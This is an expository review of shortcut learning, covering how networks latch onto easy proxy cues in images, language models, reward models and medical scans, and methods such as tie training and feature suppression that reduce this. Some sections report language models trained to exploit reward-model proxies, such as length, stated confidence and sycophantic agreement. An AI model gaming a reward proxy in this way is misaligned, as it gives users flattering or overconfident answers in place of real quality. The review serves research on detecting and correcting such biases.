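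In images, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, used the colour of each shape as a feature, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label. With an availability ratio of 4 in favour of the circle, the network relied too heavily on the circle's colour even when it predicted the label less well than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may help explain why networks use backgrounds to classify objects. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at classifying birds in the wrong surroundings.

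Hermann and colleagues also derived how amplification and predictivity trade off in a wide two-layer ReLU network. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is how far its average lies from zero in each class, which increases with predictivity. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 give μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to overtake the other. A feature with a predictivity of 0.6 would need about five times. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the effect, but not its size in a trained network.

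### The XOR theorem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses how the two cues compete during training, in a case simple enough for a full proof. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the proxy. It equals the label on all but a share λ of the examples, and the network needs only a single weight to read it. The remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers with ReLU activations and gets fresh examples at every step, so it can't memorise the exceptions.

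In the first phase, the weights for both features grow by a similar percentage at each step. Each step also adds a separate amount to the weights, and this amount is larger for the proxy by a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 for an input of 10,000 numbers. By the end of this short phase, the network's answer matches the proxy on almost every input.

The second phase takes up most of the training. The important quantity here is the margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the true label, so a large positive margin means a confident right answer. Ordinary examples now have large positive margins, while the exceptions have negative margins of about the same size. At each step, the proxy's weight grows in proportion to its current size and to

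1 − λ − (probability that the network gives to the proxy's label)

Growth therefore slows as the network becomes more confident, and would stop once its confidence matched the share of examples on which the proxy is right. In the example with 100 items, the network settled at 95% for the same reason.

Large margins on the ordinary examples slow the growth of the XOR feature. The network could learn XOR from those examples, because XOR gives the right label for them too. But it already classifies them correctly with high confidence, so training on them barely changes its weights. Each exception still produces a large update, but there are too few exceptions to compensate. As the margins increase, the growth of the XOR feature shrinks exponentially.

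The theorem covers an extreme case, in which λ is much smaller than 1/log d and the share of exceptions approaches zero as the inputs get longer. If the network trains for about as long as it would need to learn XOR without the proxy, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions.

With a fixed share of exceptions, the proxy's weight can overshoot the balance point and then begin to fall, which gives the network a chance to learn XOR. In simulations with 100-number inputs and larger values of λ, several units began tracking XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly, though other units still tracked the proxy. Retraining only the final layer might be enough to reduce the network's reliance on the proxy, because some units already track XOR.

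LaBonte and Muthukumar have no complete proof for this case, but they calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the proxy in an idealised single unit. If XOR starts with a strength of 0.01, their formula implies that it would take nearly five times as long with exceptions making up 1% of the data as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. This also suggests why discarding some ordinary examples can help, even though it leaves the network with less data.

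### When both cues are always right

Training examples where the proxy fails reward a network for learning the intended property. Without such examples, both cues fit the training data equally well, and which one the network learns depends on the network itself and the training method.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation varied together, so any one of them always gave the right label. The test pictures mixed the combinations, which showed which cue each network was using. All three kinds of network relied mainly on colour. On photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as equally good cues, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age. When the researchers took the strongest cue out of the comparison, the networks relied on the next strongest,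 so removing one proxy from a dataset may simply lead a model to use another.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order of preference among cues to simplicity bias. They estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest version of one network that could memorise its labels. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, which closely matched the order of preference. They argue that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. The same tendency probably helps networks do well on new data, since the simple rule is often the right one.

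Simplicity bias also depends on the design of the network. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed which cue a network used by changing only its activation function. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and both indicated the label. A standard ReLU network learned to use only the digit. When the digit was random and only the photograph indicated the label, the network's accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

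Teney and colleagues then used an automated search to find one activation function that favoured the photographs and another that favoured the digits. The first made the network use the photographs more, so reliance on the digit wasn't an inevitable result of gradient descent. But with long enough training, the network still came to rely mainly on the simpler cue. The search also needed validation images on which only the intended cue was informative, so a developer would already have to know about the proxy. For ordinary image classification, the search found functions very similar to those in common use, which brought little improvement.

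### Language models

A language model already has many features available before anyone trains it for a particular task. In an informal experiment, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to tell Spanish code from English prose. The model could have succeeded by using either the language or the presence of code. On Spanish prose and English code, where the two cues disagree, it used the language.

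The researchers ran similar contests between 37 features of text, in 663 pairs. They found that a single score for each feature, its feature strength, could summarise the results, much as chess ratings do for players. When a contest was left out of the calculation, the difference between the two features' scores predicted its winner about 92% of the time. Features that affect a whole passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. A developer who wants a classifier for lies therefore has to be especially careful about what else differs between the true and false examples.

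The ranking was somewhat different for probes trained on the same passages, and depended mostly on how far each feature shifted the model's average activations, which is a fairly direct counterpart of availability. An instruction that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned model toward it, but had little effect on the probes. This gives some support to reminding a model about the relevant evidence, at least when the reminder is present during fine-tuning.

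Including exceptions in the training data also helped. For each pair of features, the researchers added a third combination, labelled according to the weaker feature. The model then classified the fourth combination correctly in 69% of cases, and most failures involved lying and similar behaviours. AI agents did much of the work and nobody reviewed the code in detail, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

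Training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't remove the problem, and can add new cues. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One learned by chain of thought, with every intermediate step in one long text. The other, a recursive model, was given only the sub-problem it was solving. Both were almost perfect on computations no longer than the longest in training. On computations 25% to 50% longer, the chain-of-thought model got 24.5% right and the recursive model 99.3%.

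A collapse like this doesn't reveal what the first model had learned, so Yang and colleagues planted six cues, one at a time. Each cue always agreed with the answer in training, and the researchers broke the link in a separate test. These are the results for the chain-of-thought model:

| Planted cue | Link intact: correct | Link broken: correct | Link broken: follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by a deeply nested step | 100% | 7.0% | 92.7% |
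| Hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Combination of widely spaced results | 100% | 10.3% | 88.0% |
| Combination of results near the answer | 100% | 1.0% | 79.7% |
| Combination weighted by position | 100% | 14.7% | 69.7% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100% | 9.7% | 90.3% |

The last column shows that most of the answers followed the planted cue. The recursive model had no access to the cues and still got between 86% and 99.7% right after the links were broken. Yang and colleagues also prove that a chain-of-thought transformer only moderately larger than the recursive model could carry out the same procedure. The chain-of-thought model's failure therefore can't be explained by that kind of network being unable to implement the correct rule.

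They attribute the failure to the length of the rule. Suppose a learner has to recognise strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and trains on every string of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts just those two strings can be shorter than one that counts, and it fits all the training data, but it wrongly rejects 000111. A learner that always chose the shortest rule consistent with its data would then choose the two-string rule. Actual training at best approximates such a learner. Yang and colleagues also gave the shortcuts ideal conditions, since the planted cues were never wrong in training.

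### Shape and texture in vision

In image recognition, the best-known easy cue is texture. People identify solid objects mainly by shape, whereas networks trained on photographs often rely on surface patterns. Texture works for most photographs, but Hermann and colleagues point out that it could mislead a network about a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. In a 2018 paper, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Nicholas Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks of the time could use short stretches of an object's edge but didn't seem to represent its overall shape.

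Later evidence is less absolute. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) tested five leading networks on images that gave one object the texture of another. When the outline was the only shape cue, the networks named the object matching the shape in 35% of trials and the object matching the texture in 27%. They did use shape, but not very well. People got 87% right when asked to go by shape and 56% when asked to go by texture. The networks received no such instruction, so the comparison is uneven, but they would have scored only 61% even if either answer counted as correct.

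A broader study, led by Biyu He of New York University, appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that the researchers separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture in pictures of cats, butterflies, cars and other objects, then tested people and more than 200 networks. When recognition depended on overall shape alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) gives an example in which a network labelled a cat "crossword puzzle".

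Because so many networks show the problem, a quirk of one design is unlikely to explain it. The cause could still be something the designs share or the photographs used for training. Voss calls the problem structural, but says the paper's leading hypothesis is that it comes from training on large image collections in which texture and label reliably go together. If so, training on images in which shape and texture disagree should help, as exceptions did in the XOR simulations. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had some success with this in 2018, when they trained networks on photographs repainted with unrelated textures.

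A network might also do badly on silhouettes partly because they are an unusual kind of picture. Images in which shape and texture conflict are better evidence of which cue a network favours when both are present. Because networks rely heavily on texture, it was also unclear whether any current design perceives whole shapes as people do. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) takes up that question and introduces a new measure for studying it.

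### From small networks to current models

The proofs describe small or idealised networks that start from random weights and can rely on either of two known features. A current language model learns from text with many overlapping cues, and is then trained further on a target that may itself be a proxy, such as a reward model's score that partly tracks length. No theorem covers this whole process. Even in the informal experiment with Qwen, the ranking only partly held when six features competed at once.

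Availability is also harder to define for a pretrained model. In the synthetic data of Hermann and colleagues, a cue's availability depends on its size or amplification in the input. In a pretrained model, it also depends on what earlier training has made easy to extract. Nobody can yet calculate that from the training data, so researchers have to measure it by running contests between cues.

Larger models seem to have the same problem, though some details change with scale. In the Qwen experiment, probe rankings were almost identical across models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights, with correlations of at least 0.98, but the fine-tuned rankings agreed less closely. During fine-tuning, a 27-billion-weight model picked up harmful advice much more readily than the small one did, and lying somewhat more readily. Hermann and colleagues found that depth increases shortcut bias, but they studied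 much simpler networks, so extending their finding to models of this size would be risky.

It is also unresolved whether the number of exceptions a model sees matters, or their share of the data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, the outcome depends on the share, but in the Qwen experiment it depended on the number. This may be because fine-tuning goes over a limited set of examples repeatedly, whereas the XOR network gets new ones at every step. Collecting more data from the same source would help only if the number matters, in which case a very large dataset could correct a proxy even if exceptions made up only a tiny fraction of it.

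## Training targets that are themselves stand-ins

Exceptions in the training data can correct a cue proxy only if their labels are right. With a label proxy, more data of the same kind will only make a model better at predicting the stand-in.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals in the 2010s choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

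The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as separate health records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, so they could compare the scores with both cost and health. Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

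Both results can hold because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. Whatever the causes, a more accurate cost model would have kept the disparity. A count of recorded conditions is also a proxy, since people who see doctors less get fewer diagnoses, but clinic and laboratory measurements showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

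To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Each model was still fairly good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two labels, so a developer comparing overall performance could easily have thought the choice of label unimportant.

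Doctors' judgment corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Changing the label corrected much more. The manufacturer confirmed the disparity on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

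### Reward models

Hospitals had health records to check against. For a language model, the target property is often the quality of an answer, and no comparable record of that exists. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request, ask which they prefer, and train a reward model to predict the choice. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is therefore a stand-in for people's choices, which are themselves a stand-in for quality.

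Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two answers' rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer's reward is clearly higher and large when the rejected answer's is.

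*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data develop a much stronger link between length and reward. People may favor longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, which would be a fault in the label. Or longer answers may be better on average, which would make length a cue proxy. Both are probably true to some extent, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

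A reward with only two features shows how length acquires weight:

r = w_q × quality + w_l × length

For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's quality and length from the chosen answer's, in units that make the average squared difference 1 for each feature. Let m_q and m_l be the average differences in quality and length, and let c be the average product of the two differences. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive where training settles when differences in reward are small. They analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model but uses the same logistic formula. With two features, their result reduces to

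w_l = 2 × (m_l − c × m_q) / (1 − c²)

and swapping q and l gives the weight on quality. Here are four cases in which the chosen answer is better by 0.2 units on average:

| Average extra length of the chosen answer (m_l) | Link between quality and length (c) | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

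The first row illustrates mean bias, the simpler of the two sources of unwanted weight that Moya and colleagues identify. Chosen answers are longer on average, so the model starts rewarding length at the first training step. The second row illustrates the other source, which they call correlation leakage. Chosen answers are no longer than rejected ones on average, yet the model learns to penalise length. Better answers tend to be longer in this dataset, so chosen answers would be longer on average unless length counted against an answer of a given quality.

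In the third row the two effects cancel, because the chosen answers are longer by exactly the amount that their better quality predicts. So in this example, a correlation between length and quality does not by itself put weight on length. That happens only when length predicts people's choices better or worse than expected from quality alone, as in the last row. There, an answer half a unit worse still gets the higher reward if it is more than 1.25 units longer.

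The lucky cancellation in the third row is less likely in real reward models. The example gives the model an exact number for quality, but a real model has to estimate quality from the text and will miss some of it. Length then helps predict the part the model missed, so length gains weight even if the people choosing never cared about it.

More pairs from the same source won't help, because the weights depend only on averages, which a larger sample estimates more precisely. Moya and colleagues divide the model's loss in use into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that remains. The second part does harm only if the link between length and preference changes after training, and until then a developer may see no sign of it.

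### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in something irrelevant, such as length, with the "winner" picked at random. If the model gives one answer a higher reward, the random label contradicts that ranking half the time, so the loss on ties is lowest when the two rewards are equal. Ties don't directly affect the weight on quality, because the two answers match in quality. The last row of the table shows the weights if ties make up half the training data and differ in length as much as ordinary pairs do. The weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.06, and the weight on quality rises slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37.

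They tested the idea by training a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the size of the lobby and the age of the building, had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data. While that correlation held, the model was right about 92% of the time, whether or not its training included ties. When they reversed the correlation, the model was right 64.2% of the time with ordinary training and 86.7% with ties. When they removed it, the figures were 74.0% and 82.9%.

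Ties reduce reliance on irrelevant features but don't necessarily eliminate it. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher when these features agreed with the better option than when they opposed it. Ties cut this gap to about 45 points.

Building ties also requires some way of knowing that two answers are equally good, and any flaws in that measure carry over to the ties. A reader of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post in which the researchers explain the method, raised the case where developers can't observe quality itself, only how good an answer looks after careful inspection. The researchers agreed that ties based on careful inspection would make a model rely less on how good an answer looks at a glance, but couldn't make it track quality any better than careful inspection does.

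*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels such pairs in one direction instead of randomly, with the amount chosen to cancel the mean bias in the ordinary data. Random labels leave that bias in place and only counter its effects. Cancelling it depends on getting the amount right and does not reduce correlation leakage.

Since good ties take a lot of work to make, it matters which ones a developer uses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how much each tie would change a model's reliance on irrelevant features. A tie has no effect if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, and some ties would increase the reliance. The full calculation takes a lot of compute for a large network, but the researchers found a substitute that takes little. They train the model on ordinary pairs first, then choose the ties where its rewards for the two answers differ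 most.

A small language model trained with 500 ties chosen this way got 92.1% of hotel comparisons right when the irrelevant details favored the wrong answer, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the better answer was always the safer one, but during training it also usually had more emojis. When the emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with the selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool.

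The rule may be riskier outside such controlled tasks. The ties in these experiments came from known edits, such as deleting every emoji, so the researchers could be fairly confident that quality was unchanged. When ties are less certain, a large difference in reward could also mean that one answer really is better. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences would then favor pairs wrongly labeled as ties and train the model to ignore real differences in quality.

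### Moving from one proxy to another

All these methods target features that somebody has already identified. In Scimeca and colleagues' image experiments, networks that could no longer use the cue they relied on most switched to the next one, and something similar can happen with rewards. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to score highly with a widely used type of reward model. They subtracted a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, testing three penalty levels, including zero, with four random seeds each.

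The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its stated confidence also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

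Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy where they had started, which shows that the penalty caused the change, but it is less clear how. Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty discourages hedging and that the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, so training that used to make answers longer now makes them more confident. That fits the results, but shorter answers might also be less accurate because they leave the model less space to reason. Repeating the experiment with a reward model whose scores don't depend on confidence would help to separate the two explanations.

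A penalty on length could also favour sycophantic answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and had been told they were. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the request. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

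Developers can miss substitution because they usually check a length correction on answers similar to those they used to estimate it. They measure how strongly a reward model favours length on a fixed collection of answers and subtract that amount, so the corrected rewards are almost bound to look good on a similar collection. Training then pushes the language model toward whatever now scores highest, which may be unlike anything in either collection.

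Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can defeat any test based on the fixed collection alone, even one that uses the true quality of every answer in it. They keep the collection, the rewards and the correction the same, and vary only the starting language model. Depending on that model, the correction can remove the bias cleanly, improve quality while moving some reliance to another proxy, move the reliance without improving quality, or overshoot and make the answers worse. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train with and without the correction, then compare the resulting answers for quality and for other proxies. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

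Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias cleanly. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, and for two of these the drop appeared in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve improved the quality of the answers produced, but their developers hadn't checked a stated set of other proxies. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured the effect on answer quality. The problem is mostly missing evidence, and some of the methods may work well.

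### The cost of correcting for length

A correction can also overcorrect for the feature it targets. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across a set of open-ended requests, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same request, the four most advanced reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link between length and reward was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer answers. The overall correlation was low partly because it combined requests that call for answers of very different lengths.

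Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested the same kind of correction on RM-Bench, a benchmark that comes close to a separating test for style. Each item has a right and a wrong answer, and the benchmark's creators had each one written in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as bold text and lists. In the Easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the Normal ones the styles match, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on all three. These are the results for two reward models, FsfairX and GRM:

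| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected for length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected for length | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

The correction nearly removed GRM's preference for elaborate answers. GRM's Easy score fell, but this is hardly a loss because much of the original score came from style. For FsfairX, the same method reversed the preference, so the model still relied on length. It did much worse when the right answer was longer than when it was shorter, even though the average didn't change.

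RM-Bench varies style artificially, so it doesn't measure how often extra length carries useful information. RewardBench, another benchmark, gives a rough idea because its answers weren't rewritten to vary in style. The correction lowered FsfairX's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% when the better answer was longer and raised it from 77.9% to 86.0% when the better answer was shorter. The gain seems worth the loss if real requests resemble those in the benchmark, but a developer whose users mostly want detailed explanations might reasonably choose not to use the correction.

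Correcting the reward model also affects the language models trained with it, but whether they improve depends on how their answers are judged. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label preferences and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. When they added a simple length penalty to GRM's scores, the trained model's answers became about 28% shorter. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. The win rate statistically adjusted for length, however, rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. If the judge favours answers simply because they are long, the adjusted figure is the better measure of quality. But if the shorter answers left out things that users needed, the adjustment may hide a real loss in quality.

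### Changing the data or changing the model

A developer can change the data that produced the preference for style, or find the part of the network responsible for it, instead of adjusting the score afterward. Researchers have recently tested both approaches on RM-Bench.

Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs without adding or relabelling any. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, then sampled many slightly different versions of the network and looked at how losses on the training pairs varied with losses on the Easy and Hard comparisons. If versions that do better on a training pair also tend to do better on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. They used these estimates to weight every pair, aiming for better results on Hard and worse results on Easy, then retrained the reward model.

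Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, left the training alone and edited the network's activations. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one in plain text. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many simpler features, let them find ten features that responded strongly and consistently to formatting. They set these to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Here are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

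| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data, 3 targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Reweighted data, 15 targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 |
| Suppressed features | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 |

The last row is the best result from Sun and colleagues' main experiment and comes from a different reward model. Their average gain on Hard across six models was 7.3 points. The near-tie between the last two rows is therefore weak evidence about which method is better. Neither method removes the preference for style. With three targets, reweighting still left a gap of 17 points between Easy and Hard, down from about 45.

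The second row gives results for a refined version of the reweighting. The first version had badly damaged performance on safety questions that the model should answer rather than refuse, and Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs. They then set separate targets for each subject area. This improved the average on RM-Bench but lowered accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler version. RM-Bench supplied both the targets and the main test, so the larger drop on RewardBench 2 may mean that the finer targets fitted RM-Bench too closely.

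Reweighting can be done without naming the proxy, but it requires a benchmark on which the proxy causes errors. The model must also be retrained, although the weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked on the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, and partly on a Llama model. Suppressing features takes little compute and is easy to undo, but it requires a named proxy, matched pairs of answers and a sparse autoencoder that suits the network. Sun and colleagues found most of the formatting features in the second to fourth layers, where networks tend to process the surface form of the text. A confident or flattering tone depends more on meaning, so it may be harder to remove without damaging the model's judgment of content.

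A similar method from Shinoda and colleagues fixes selected neurons at their typical values and covers five style features at once. It avoided most of the losses on Easy, but largely because it changed little. Accuracy on Hard rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for GRM and fell slightly for FsfairX.

RM-Bench is also a fixed collection of answers, so Lamparth and colleagues' proof implies that it can't show whether either method would still work under further training. Correcting several proxies together might leave fewer alternatives for a language model to exploit. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) do this in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* by adding a penalty during training whenever the reward correlates with any feature on a list, such as length or tone. Even then, testing the trained language model could rule out substitution only among the proxies the developer had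 thought to measure.

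## Correct answers without the intended evidence

An evaluator can run a partial-input test without first naming a proxy. They only need to know which evidence a correct answer should require, and then remove it. Most corrections for reward models, by contrast, require a developer to name a proxy, such as length, before testing for it.

### The test and its baselines

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure for a partial-input baseline. The evaluator cuts every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced examples, and tests it. This shows what a model could learn from the remaining input. Researchers who study large existing models often skip the training and withhold part of the input, which shows what the model already gets from the rest. When the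 missing part is an image, they call this a blind test.

A test score needs a baseline. The usual one is chance, but when some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common answer can beat guessing. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) includes yes/no and four-option questions about 3D brain scans, with a combined chance accuracy of 39.5%. Picking the most common answer for each question template gets 49.4% without a scan. The best vision-language model tested, a model that takes both images and text, got 47.5%. This is above chance, which could suggest some skill at reading scans, but it is below the stricter baseline.

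A score below the baseline doesn't show that the model ignored the scans, either. Two clinicians who looked at the scans averaged 48.9% on a sample of the questions. Many of the recorded answers came from software measurements or clinical tests, which nobody can reproduce by eye.

Testing models with part of the input removed first became widely known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels. In 2018, groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak found that models could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan's group got 67% with a simple model, about twice what guessing would give. The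 workers had fallen into habits, such as using particular words to contradict a caption. Someone reading one pair at a time would be unlikely to notice these habits because they only show up across many pairs.

A high score therefore proves that unintended patterns are enough to answer many of the questions, whether or not a given model uses them.

### Chest X-rays without the lungs

The metal token in the 2018 pneumonia study was easy to identify once someone noticed it. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested for shortcuts in chest X-rays without having to identify specific ones. They trained separate networks on full images, images without the lungs, and images with only the lungs. They made two versions of each masked set, one masked along the outline of the lungs and the other along a rectangle around them, because an outline still reveals the lungs'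 shape.

Networks trained on images with the whole rectangle missing still reached an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia, the lowest of the five conditions tested. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so the rest of the image contained more useful information than those three facts.

For all five conditions, networks trained on full images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs. Some of this could reflect real signs of disease, since the heart lies outside the outline of the lungs and fluid around the lungs may be visible at their edges. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read some of the masked images. The resident found the condition in only two of 35 cases where it was present but the lungs were missing, and one of those was an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view.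 The resident also found many full images hard to read without knowing the direction of the X-ray, so the comparison is only suggestive. The networks may also have done badly on lung-only images partly because they had never seen such images in training.

A shortcut specific to one dataset should stop working on another. When Sourget and colleagues tested on full X-rays from a different collection, the networks trained on images with the lungs removed had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63. But networks trained only on the lungs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.67, so much of the drop probably had causes other than the shortcut, such as differences in patients or equipment.

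### The right region but the wrong feature

Masking tests whether a region matters to a network, but a region can contain several features. Sourget and colleagues ran into this problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose partly from photographs of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The networks seemed to rely on the disc, as intended, because they got an AUROC of 0.78 from the disc alone and only 0.58 without it, or 0.44 when a whole rectangle was missing. An explanation map, made by covering patches of the image and measuring how the output changed, also highlighted the disc.

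Doctors compare the size of a pale cup inside the disc with the size of the disc. Disc size alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. When the researchers enlarged the visible region in the glaucoma images only, the AUROC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried, so the network was clearly sensitive to the size of the visible region. This doesn't prove that it uses disc size in ordinary photographs, because the enlargement also exposed some tissue around the disc. But the map can't rule out that it does, because disc size and the cup-to-disc ratio are both features of the same area.

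Maps are more useful when the proxy and the disease signs are in different places. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied images made by sending pulses of light into tissue and recording the sound waves they produce. The images came from two scanners of the same make and model, and some showed patients with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries, usually in the legs). After the researchers corrected each scanner's visible defects, a network could still tell which scanner had produced an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. When it used a 3-by-3-millimetre patch of tissue, about 1% of the image, the AUROC was 0.98.

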